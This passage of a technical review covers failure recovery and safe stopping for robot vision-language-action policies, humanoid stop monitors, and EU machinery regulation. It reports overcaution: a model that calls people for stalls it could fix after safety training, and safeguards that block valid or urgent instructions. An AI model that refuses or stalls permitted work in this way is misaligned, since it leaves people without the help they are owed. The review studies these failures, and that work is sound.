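The simplest way to go back is to reverse what the arm has just done. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, added this ability to three VLAs without changing the models themselves. A small failure predictor, similar to SAFE, triggers a controller that works as follows:

1. While the policy is in control, the controller records how far the arm actually moves at each step. It doesn't record the commands, because a blocked arm would later "undo" movements it had never made.
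2. When the estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold, between 0.90 and 0.99 depending on the model, the controller pauses the policy.
3. It replays the recorded movements in reverse, including those of the gripper, either for a fixed number of steps or until the estimate drops.
4. It returns control to the policy and ignores new alarms for 50 steps. In the main tests, it could retreat up to three times per run.

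| Policy on LIBERO's long tasks | Success alone | Success with backtracking | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST, a version of π0 that writes tokens | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The policies had the same time limit with and without backtracking, so extra time can't explain the gains.

Backtracking can also spoil a run that would have succeeded. If S and F are the shares of runs that succeed and fail without help, b the share of successes it spoils and c the share of failures it rescues, the success rate changes by

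c · F − b · S

π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time on one set of short tasks, so a recovery method that spoiled 1% of those successes would have lowered the success rate even if it rescued every failure. On the long tasks, a threshold of 0.90 with retreats of up to 150 steps lowered π0.5's success rate to 92.8%.

Landeg and Tambe describe their method as recovery for "frozen VLAs", by which they mean models whose weights stay fixed. Their tests cover failures in general, and the method could fail on a robot that has stopped moving. If the arm never started, it has no path to retrace. If it has stood still for 60 steps, the last 60 movements in its record are near zero, so a 50-step retreat would barely move it. Leaving motionless steps out of the record should solve the second problem.

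### Returning to a stored position

A robot that stores whole joint positions can return to one of them however long it has stood still. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLoop*, combine such a memory with a forecast of danger. Their predictor uses camera images, joint readings and the policy's proposed movement to estimate the probability of a hazard and the time until it occurs. It does this separately for hazards to the robot's body, such as collisions, and hazards to objects, such as drops. The time to the hazard is expressed as

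Δ = min(t_hazard − t, τ) / τ

where t is the current step, t_hazard the step at which the hazard would occur and τ the number of steps the forecast covers. If τ is 40 and a collision is 10 steps away, Δ is 0.25. If no hazard is coming, Δ is 1.

About once a second, a small decision network chooses whether to continue, store the current joint position as a safe waypoint, or go back. To go back, the robot selects the stored position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds none, it doesn't go back. After the robot returns, the policy generates a new movement, which may differ from the one that led to danger.

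Lou and colleagues compared several responses in 384 simulated runs each, with π0 as the policy. Two of them used alarms from SAFE.

| Response to predicted danger | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New movement from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| Stop after a SAFE alarm | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
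| Backtrack after a SAFE alarm | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

About three times as many runs had body hazards when the robot tried again on the spot as when it used SafeLoop. The researchers say this is because a new movement often can't free an arm that is already wedged. SafeLoop improved safety but hardly changed the success rate. When the robot halted every time the researchers' own predictor detected a risk, it almost never completed a task.

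The SafeLoop study counts getting stuck as a body hazard, along with collisions and uncontrolled movement. In tests on real robot arms that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs per task, SafeLoop reduced these hazards by about 78% while the success rate stayed about the same. The results combine all three hazards, so they don't show how many stalls SafeLoop prevented or ended.

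### Choosing a new goal or avoiding an old mistake

Some VLAs generate an image of how the scene should look a moment later, then produce movements that lead there. *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses these images to redirect the robot. Before the robot moves, the VLA generates a series of 12 such images as milestones, starting from the undisturbed scene. If something goes wrong, a selector compares five of them: the milestone for the current stage, the one before it, and those one, two and four stages ahead. For the next five action chunks, the VLA works toward the best one. This is similar to naming the next step, but with a picture instead of words.

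The researchers tested the method in simulation by displacing the gripper or by moving or tipping over an object. Success rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the system was given the time of the disturbance, but only to 64.4% when it had to detect the disturbance itself. Using images of the robot's actual past as goals gave 62.3%, which suggests that being able to skip ahead helps. On a real robot, the method succeeded in 61.1% of 90 trials. A hand that barely moves despite continued commands can trigger the method, but none of the disturbances in the tests was a freeze.

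A robot may also return to the same mistake each time it tries again. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, address this by making the place of a repeated failure off limits. A probe reads the positions of objects from the internal activity of OpenVLA-OFT. If the gripper closes on nothing or drops the object, the robot backs off and tries again. After another failure in the same area, the software places a sphere of radius r around the failure point. If the hand is heading straight for the centre from a distance D, its next step may be at most

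γ · (D² − r²) / (2D)

where γ sets how gradually the limit takes effect. With a radius of 5 centimetres and a γ of 0.2, the hand may move 0.75 centimetres per step at a distance of 10 centimetres, 0.18 at 6 centimetres, and not at all at the surface of the sphere. It can still move sideways.

In simulated scenes with changes such as different lighting or camera positions, the method raised success from 69.6% to 74.1%. In one breakdown of 2,591 tasks, the policy completed 151 only with the method, completed 1,643 with or without it, and failed 724 both ways. It presumably completed the remaining 73 only without the method.

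*ProbeAct* also adds to the evidence that a network can contain the right information while the arm does the wrong thing. In failed runs, the gripper first closed an average of 34.9 centimetres from the object, while the probe's estimate of the object's position, read from the same computation, was off by about 10 centimetres. However, the method recognises failures by what happens when the gripper closes, lifts or lets go, so an arm that hovered over a carrot without closing its gripper would not trigger it.

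### Teaching a model to correct a motionless arm

Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, included standstills in their training data. They generated the data automatically in a simulator:

1. A motion planner carries out a task correctly. The software then repeats the task but shifts the hand, rotates it or holds the arm still for a while.
2. If the task fails, the software pairs a position from the failed run with one from the correct run. The difference between them is the proposed correction. For a motionless arm, the target lies 3 to 10 steps further along the correct path.
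3. The software replays the failed run with the correction and keeps the example only if the task now succeeds.
4. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters learns from these examples to name the current subtask, the type of failure and the correction.

About a fifth of the roughly 131,000 failure examples showed a motionless arm. In use, the model checks the robot every ten steps and, if it detects a failure, moves the arm itself before returning control to the VLA.

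In 75 simulated runs per policy, this raised OpenVLA's successes from 11 to 28 and OpenVLA-OFT's from 68 to 74. The increase for π0-FAST, from 59 to 62, could be due to chance. In one run, OpenVLA's arm was nearly frozen at the start, but the model nudged it toward the correct path and OpenVLA then completed the task. A frozen robot needs this kind of correction, but this is a single example, and Lin and colleagues give no separate success rate for motionless arms.

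The training seems to be essential. The model correctly identified the type of failure in 83.7% of 1,712 new examples, compared with 19.6% for GPT-4o.

### Comparing the methods

None of the five methods changes the VLA's own weights, but all of them need something else to be trained.

| Method | Extra training | Added delay | Real-robot tests | Evidence on freezes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Failure predictor, from about 8,000 to 20,000 runs labelled as success or failure | 25 to 150 steps per retreat | None | None |
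| SafeLoop | Hazard predictor, from labelled hazards, and a decision network | Time for each return; the predictor runs alongside the policy | 75 runs | Stuck arms counted together with other hazards |
| ProbeAct | Position probe, from 50,000 samples | 6 steps on average in tasks that would have succeeded anyway | None | None |
| Imagined milestones | Selector, from up to 2,000 simulated recovery attempts | 190 seconds before each run; almost none afterwards | 90 trials | Lack of movement can trigger it, but not tested |
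| FailSafe | Vision-language model, from about 187,000 examples | 3.8 to 9.1 seconds per run | None | Trained on motionless arms; one example of a recovery |

For a robot that has stopped, the best-tested remedies are still the small push in Chen and colleagues' study and the instruction that names the next step. Backtracking would be the easiest of the five to add to an existing robot, because its training examples only need to be labelled as successes or failures, and a simulator can supply those labels. SafeLoop has the strongest evidence that a return can be made less hazardous on real hardware.

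### The danger of an automatic restart

Someone who sees a motionless arm may assume that it is off and reach in to remove an object or check a cable. If the recovery software then restarts the arm, they have little time to react. A gripper that accelerates at 2 m/s² reaches a hand 20 centimetres away in

t = √(2 × 0.2 / 2) ≈ 0.45 seconds

A slow detector makes this more likely, because it gives people more time to approach before the robot moves again. Slow computation has the same effect even when nothing is wrong. The VLA that Shin and colleagues used took about 7.5 seconds to compute each normal chunk, so a robot that waited for every chunk would often look stalled.

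Suh and colleagues, citing *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (Zuo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), write that "unexpected activation" accounted for over 60% of 303 human–robot incidents. This figure doesn't give the probability that a restart will hurt someone, because restarts that harm nobody aren't counted as incidents. As Suh and colleagues cite it, the figure also doesn't separate robots that restarted themselves after a stall from robots that a coworker switched on.

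The injuries can be severe. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) covers 54 accidents with stationary robots, drawn from US reports of serious workplace injuries. The accidents caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. They had various causes, not only restarts.

Going back is particularly risky because a path that was clear a minute ago may now have a person in it. The backtracking controller replays its old movements without planning a new path. SafeLoop checks its path for collisions, but this protects a person only if the robot's picture of its surroundings includes them. The tests of the five methods measured what happened to tasks and objects, but didn't measure what happens when a person reaches in.

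A cautious robot would restart by itself only if its sensors had shown that the area was clear throughout the stop. Otherwise it would wait for someone outside its reach to confirm. It could also announce the restart and begin slowly. At 0.05 m/s, the gripper would take four seconds to cover the same 20 centimetres.

### When to call a person

The planner often decides whether a robot should recover by itself or call for help, since this requires judging what has gone wrong. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models make this decision. A robot should recover by itself if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy. It should check that the remedy worked before resuming the task. The robot should call a person if damage is continuing, can't be undone or is beyond its ability to repair.

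In one test case, a robot has to open an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with hot steam. It pulls the handle, presses the release button and pulls again, then turns the manual override key and pulls once more, but the door stays locked and the error remains. The correct response is to stop trying, leave the machine on standby and notify a technician. After only one failed pull, trying again might have been reasonable, so the robot needs a record of what it has already tried.

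The models received a task and a sequence of two to eight images. In 99 cases the robot could recover by itself, and in 53 it needed a person. For a fully correct answer, a model had to choose the right response, identify the cause and propose a workable next action. The shares of fully correct answers below are calculated from the error rates that Cui and colleagues report for each stage.

| Model | Chose recovery when it was right | Fully correct recovery | Called a person when it was right | Fully correct call |
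|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.6% | 47% | 90.6% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.5% | 32% | 90.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.6% | 44% | 64.2% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.4% | 26% | 84.9% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 80.8% | 26% | 9.4% | 8% |

The two models that were best at recognising when they needed a person chose recovery in only about half of the cases that allowed it. Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in 22.2% of the recoverable cases and chose some other wrong response in another 22.2%. By contrast, Qwen, a smaller open model, tried to recover in 84.9% of the cases that required a person. In the autoclave example, that would mean continuing to pull at a locked door.

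The models also had to judge whether the task was advancing, stalled or going backwards. GPT-6 Astra was right 63.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was right 61.3% of the time. A planner that judges progress this poorly would benefit from a separate monitor that measures whether the joints have moved. All the images came from a video generator, and no robot carried out the proposed actions, so even a fully correct answer doesn't show that the recovery would have worked.

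Safety training can make a model call for help too often. After Cui and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 40,000 safety examples, it no longer attempted to recover in any case that required a person. But the share of recoverable cases in which it called for a person rose from 7.1% to 55.6%. Somebody would have to stay near a robot like that to deal with stalls it could have ended itself, and each visit would bring them within reach of the arm.

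## Stopping in a state that is safe

A robot that has called for help may wait minutes for someone to arrive, so it needs a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without creating new danger. Most machines reach a safe state when they lose power. A saw without electricity stops cutting and stays stopped even if the computers controlling it crash. Cutting power works less well for a robot that is holding something, gripping someone or standing on two legs.

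### Three ways to stop a machine

EN 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A Category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A Category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled stop but leaves the power on.

The table applies them to four robots. It assumes that the fixed arm has brakes that engage when the power goes off.

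| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm with an empty gripper | Stops abruptly, and the brakes hold it | Stops smoothly, then the brakes hold it | Motors hold the pose while the controller works |
| Arm holding a pan of hot oil | Oil may spill, and a gripper that needs power drops the pan | Less oil spills, but the same gripper drops the pan when the power goes off | Pan stays up until someone takes it or the power fails |
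| Gripper closed on a person's wrist | Lets go if it needs power to grip, stays shut if a spring or locking gear holds it | Same result, but later | Keeps squeezing |
| Walking humanoid | Falls | Falls when the power goes off, unless it has sat down or has support | Stands while its balance software works |

For the pan and the wrist, the design of the gripper matters more than the stop category. A gripper that opens without power frees the wrist but drops the pan, while one that stays shut holds the pan but traps the wrist. The best response is to set the pan down or open the fingers to release the wrist, but none of the three categories includes such a movement. If the main policy has frozen, the movement has to come from a fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over when the policy fails or is stopped.

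### Why a humanoid can't simply lose power

A humanoid without power falls quickly. If it were a rigid body with its centre of mass at height h above its feet, a small initial lean θ₀ would grow as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t / √(h/g))

If h is 0.7 metres, a 3° lean grows to 30° in about 0.8 seconds. A real humanoid would probably fall sooner, because its knees fold.

Its safe state is therefore to stand upright under active control, which takes power, sensors and working software. Safety standards for machines assume the opposite, that a machine is safe once it has no power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". To locate it precisely, the Siemens researchers surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with conventional safety equipment. The robot moved a small cube between two workstations in a cell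 of 3 by 1.5 metres, and a stop worked as follows:

1. A light curtain across the open side of the cell detects a person, or someone presses the emergency stop.
2. A safety-rated controller decides that the robot must stop and sends it a wireless message.
3. Software on the robot receives the message and tells the walking policy to halt in a balanced stance.

A watchdog timer triggers the same halt if messages stop arriving. The robot resumes only after a person resets the system, which reduces the risk of an unexpected restart.

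To certify such a chain, engineers have to show how rarely each part fails in a dangerous way. They also have to show that the system detects most faults and that one cause won't disable duplicated parts together. The resulting probabilities of dangerous failure per hour add up:

P_total = P_detection + P_evaluation + P_reaction

In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine, the three values are about 0.9, 5.0 and 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. The total of 7.4, or one dangerous failure in roughly 136 million hours, meets the requirement for the highest performance level. The reaction part is two contactors, switches that cut the power. Manufacturers know how many cycles contactors survive, and the controller checks that they have opened.

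In the humanoid, a wireless receiver, an ordinary computer and a proprietary balance policy replace the contactors. Nobody has established how often this combination fails dangerously, so P_total can't be calculated, however reliable the light curtain is. Ding and colleagues don't claim certification for the complete robot.

Their feasibility study showed that the robot can stop when it loses its connection. They interrupted the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. With only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 22%. They left it to later work to measure how often the system stops the robot needlessly and how far the robot travels before it stands still.

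A balancing robot also can't stop arbitrarily fast. If it brakes too hard, it falls, and if one foot is in the air, it has to complete the step first. The physical stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, far longer than the rest of the chain. This affects where the light curtain can go. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between curtain and hazard as

S = K · T + C

where K is a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, T the total stopping time and C an allowance for how far a hand can reach before the curtain detects it. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T at about 1.1 seconds. For a curtain that detects objects at least 30 millimetres wide, C is 0.13 metres, so S is about 1.9 metres, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. Their total assumes a normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. With the 192 milliseconds that the watchdog allows, T rises to about 1.3 seconds and S to about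 2.2 metres. The robot might also be walking toward the curtain, which would require still more room.

This stop looks like Category 2 because the power stays on, but Ding and colleagues tentatively say it resembles Category 1. They leave open whether and when the power would eventually go off.

### Finding the moments when a robot can stop

Someone may press an emergency stop at any moment, including while the robot leans over a conveyor with one arm extended. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask from which states a humanoid would survive the stop. They define

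V(x) = probability that the fallback controller, starting from state x, reaches a stable stance in time without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint beyond its limits

A state x is safely stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold α. The set of all such states is the safe-stoppable envelope. The envelope is specific to one fallback controller, and a better controller would enlarge it.

A humanoid has too many joints and contacts for an exact calculation, so Sun and colleagues train a neural network to estimate V:

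1. A G1 takes an object from a conveyor cart, carries it away and puts it down, while software records the robot's states.
2. A simulator restores a recorded state and runs the fallback controller. The state counts as safe if the robot reaches an upright stance with its arms in a default posture, and as unsafe if it falls or collides.
3. The network learns to predict these labels.
4. In the next round, the software takes more samples from the stretches where the network's errors were largest, which tend to lie near the edge of the envelope.

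This targeted sampling reduced the number of labelled states needed. With 7,339 labelled states from 54 simulated runs, the monitor recognised 87.9% of unsafe states and 94.3% of safe ones. Uniform sampling over the same number of runs raised these rates slightly, to 89.2% and 94.8%, but needed 12,564 states. With about 7,200 uniformly sampled states from 30 runs, the monitor recognised only 78.3% of unsafe states.

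In one simulated test set, stopping would have been unsafe in 30.5% of the states. In most of these cases, the robot stayed upright with its legs still, but its upper body hit something because the fallback controller moves the arms to their default posture without accounting for what is around them. Stopping was riskiest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The same arm movement could hit a person leaning in to help.

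The monitor could also trigger the stop itself, before the robot leaves the envelope. The number of unnecessary stops would depend on the threshold.

| Setting in simulation | Unsafe states recognised | Safe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 99.4% | 62.1% |
| Intermediate | 94.1% | 93.6% |
| Least cautious | 81.5% | 98.9% |

At the most cautious setting, the monitor would trigger a stop in 38% of the states from which the robot could safely have continued. On five new runs recorded with a real G1, it correctly classified 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. Uniform sampling of the same number of training runs did about as well (93.3% and 77.3%), though it needed more data. The labels for the real runs came from stops in the simulator. Sun and colleagues leave using the monitor to control when the robot stops for future work. When the simulated floor had more grip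 than usual, the monitor correctly classified 74.7% of unsafe states, a worse result, because the sudden stop could tip the robot over its feet.

Recognising more than 99% of unsafe states doesn't show that a monitor meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. The percentage is a share of recorded states, not a failure rate per hour, and it leaves out crashed computers and broken sensors. If a robot entered one unsafe state an hour, a monitor that missed 0.62% of them would miss one about every 161 hours. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later wrote that a monitor of this kind doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

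### Teaching a policy to hold still

A fixed arm doesn't have to balance, but a VLA that controls one may still have to stop partway through a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies trained with earlier methods not to carry out a certain task. Some of these policies never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the beginning, but turned it on every time when they took over from the original policy halfway through. Others left their task unfinished but dropped the bottle the arm was holding.

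Liu and colleagues' own method, SAFI, teaches the policy what to do instead. They first check in simulation that holding still prevents the task and causes no accident. Then they take human demonstrations of the prohibited task and replace the recorded commands. The arm's movement becomes zero throughout each action chunk, and the gripper keeps the command it had at the start of the chunk. Demonstrations of permitted tasks keep their original commands. The training minimises

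L = error on the prohibited task (target: hold still) + error on permitted tasks (target: original movement)

where each error is the average absolute difference between predicted and target commands. An operator who hesitates during a recording teaches a policy to pause in much the same way, but here the pauses are deliberate and belong to one task.

The target for "no movement" has to be converted to the network's scale, which runs from −1 to 1 and spans most of the recorded movements. If that scale covers movements from −1 to +3 centimetres, a standstill corresponds to −0.5, and an output of 0 would move the hand by 1 centimetre.

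The table shows what happened in simulation when each version of OpenVLA-OFT took over during a prohibited task.

| Policy that took over | Completed the prohibited task | Dropped an object or had another physical incident |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained away from the demonstrated movements | 12.2% | 16.3% |
| Trained to return to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
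| SAFI | 1.3% | 0.0% |

With SAFI, the object in the gripper ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from its position at the takeover, compared with 27.6 centimetres for the policy that learned to return to the start. Success on permitted tasks fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9% on one set and from 94.2% to 93.1% on another.

The researchers trained one type of model with a single random seed and tested it on tasks where holding still was known to work. SAFI also can't detect a danger that arises during a task. Developers choose the prohibited task before training, and in the tests a separate program switched control to the new policy. On a real robot, a monitor or a person would have to trigger the switch.

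### Robots that start without a task

SAFI has to teach holding still because ordinary training rarely does. The October 2026 study *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* gave six VLAs an empty instruction, and all of them moved. Five completed one of the ten tasks possible in the scene in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but its arm nearly always went to the stove.

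Blocking movement whenever the instruction is empty would not solve this, because the models behaved similarly when told "do something" or "xxx". When two versions of GR00T received requests they couldn't carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese", one completed some other task in 61% of episodes and the other in 73%. Both nearly always carried out the right task when the request was feasible, so the words determined which task the arm performed but not whether it moved.

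The study tested three remedies. The first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of every instruction. The second was the gate, which holds the arm still if the instruction hardly changes the first action chunk. The third replaced 15% of GR00T's training instructions with empty, neutral or random text and trained the model to keep the robot still in those cases.

| Remedy | When there was no task | When there was a real task |
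|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | Kept none of the six models still, and three completed more unrequested tasks | SmolVLA's success fell from 75.5% to 1.0%, and two other models lost 12 to 13.5 points |
| Gate | Held the arm in 96–100% of episodes with five models, 66–100% with π0.5 | Wrongly held the arm in 0–5% of episodes with five models, 22% with π0.5 |
| Training to hold still | No completed tasks in 1,800 episodes, but the arm stayed within 5 cm in anywhere from 1% to 100%, depending on the input and training run | Success of 91.5–95.0%, compared with 92.5% without this training |

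The gate's threshold is based on the model's own randomness. The researchers gave each model the same instruction ten times in each of 50 scenes and measured how much its chunks differed. They set the threshold so that 95% of these differences fell below it.

The comparison partly explains why the gate wrongly blocked some instructions to π0.5. If a person asks for the task that the model would have performed anyway, the chunks with and without the instruction nearly match, so the gate treats the request as meaningless. The wrongly blocked instructions came mainly from three tasks, including the one π0.5 most often performed without an instruction.

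The trained models drifted because their outputs were small but not zero. An arm that moves 0.2 millimetres per step in one direction travels 6 centimetres in 300 steps. The models had also learned to recognise a missing task only from text. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, they started every time and completed some other task in 66–70% of episodes.

### When holding still is the wrong response

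A safeguard that holds a robot still can also keep it from starting a task, as the gate did with more than a fifth of π0.5's valid instructions. If one of those instructions had been to take a smoking pan off the hob, the safeguard would have kept the robot from providing the protection it was there to give.

Training can have the same effect. When Liu and colleagues left out demonstrations of permitted tasks, the policy still avoided the prohibited task, but its success rate on permitted tasks dropped to zero, presumably because it had learned to hold still during those too. A developer who measured only how reliably the robot stopped would have rated this policy highly. Tests of such safeguards therefore need to include valid instructions, including some urgent ones if the robot has safety duties.

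Even a well-timed hold can do harm. SAFI repeats the gripper's current command, so a gripper that had closed on a wrist would stay closed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if an object is unstable or contact has already begun, the robot may need to make a controlled movement, such as setting the object down or withdrawing, but they leave these responses to future work.

A robot that might face such situations needs several fallbacks and a way to choose among them. The choice depends on what the robot is holding and touching, which the gripper's position and force readings can partly show. A "let go" command could also bypass the language model and go directly to the gripper, like the direct path for "stop". But opening the gripper immediately would drop a pan if the robot were holding one, so the robot would still need to distinguish a pan from a wrist or let a person choose.

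### What standards and law require

ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It and the specification ISO/TS 15066 cover four ways for people and robots to work together. The robot can stand still while a safety-rated system monitors the stop, let a person guide it by hand, adjust its speed to its distance from the person, or keep its power and force within limits. According to Ding and colleagues, these rules are based on the assumption that a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power.

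ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for robots that balance actively, but in August 2026 Ding and colleagues still found no dedicated standard for industrial humanoids. In a review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) found that researchers have been slow to adopt the standards that do exist.

The new rules for machines in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, apply from 20 January 2027. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept that date, according to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

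The regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or an expected validation signal fails to arrive in time. The last condition is in effect a watchdog timer. Where relevant, a remote supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must also alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that require intervention. Being able to move a stopped machine matters when it is an obstacle, like the driverless cars that blocked emergency crews.

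The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until January. It requires a normal stop to end with the power off, unless the work requires the power to stay on and the control system monitors the standstill. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and must, where necessary, trigger or permit protective movements. The emergency stop rule comes closest to what is needed for the gripper on a wrist.

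The new regulation requires an independent assessment of some learned controllers. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. A learned monitor that triggers a humanoid's emergency stop would ensure a safety function, but it is less clear whether it counts as self-evolving if its network no longer changes after training. A VLA that only moves objects would not fall into this group merely because it is a neural network.

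EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the July amendment moves the technical rules for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add these more detailed requirements by 2 August 2028. They will cover subjects such as risk management, data, documentation and the reporting of serious incidents. They will apply only if the machine belongs to a category subject to third-party assessment and its AI either serves as a safety component or could endanger people if it fails. The British government expects few current machines to qualify.

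In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the delay using a hypothetical forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping into its path, so it never brakes. Afterwards, there is no record to show why. They argue that the amendment leaves protections against such cases uncertain until 2028. EUROGIP points out that the regulation's general health and safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

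The law can apply to the forklift because emergency braking is a safety function, which the regulation defines as a protective function that, "if it fails, could result in an increase of that risk". The regulation therefore covers a failure to act when the action is part of the machine's protection. None of the provisions described here creates a general duty for a robot to carry out an instruction, even when standing still leaves someone in danger. If a robot freezes on its way to a smoking pan, whether a safety function has failed may depend on whether its maker designed it to prevent fires or only to help with cooking.
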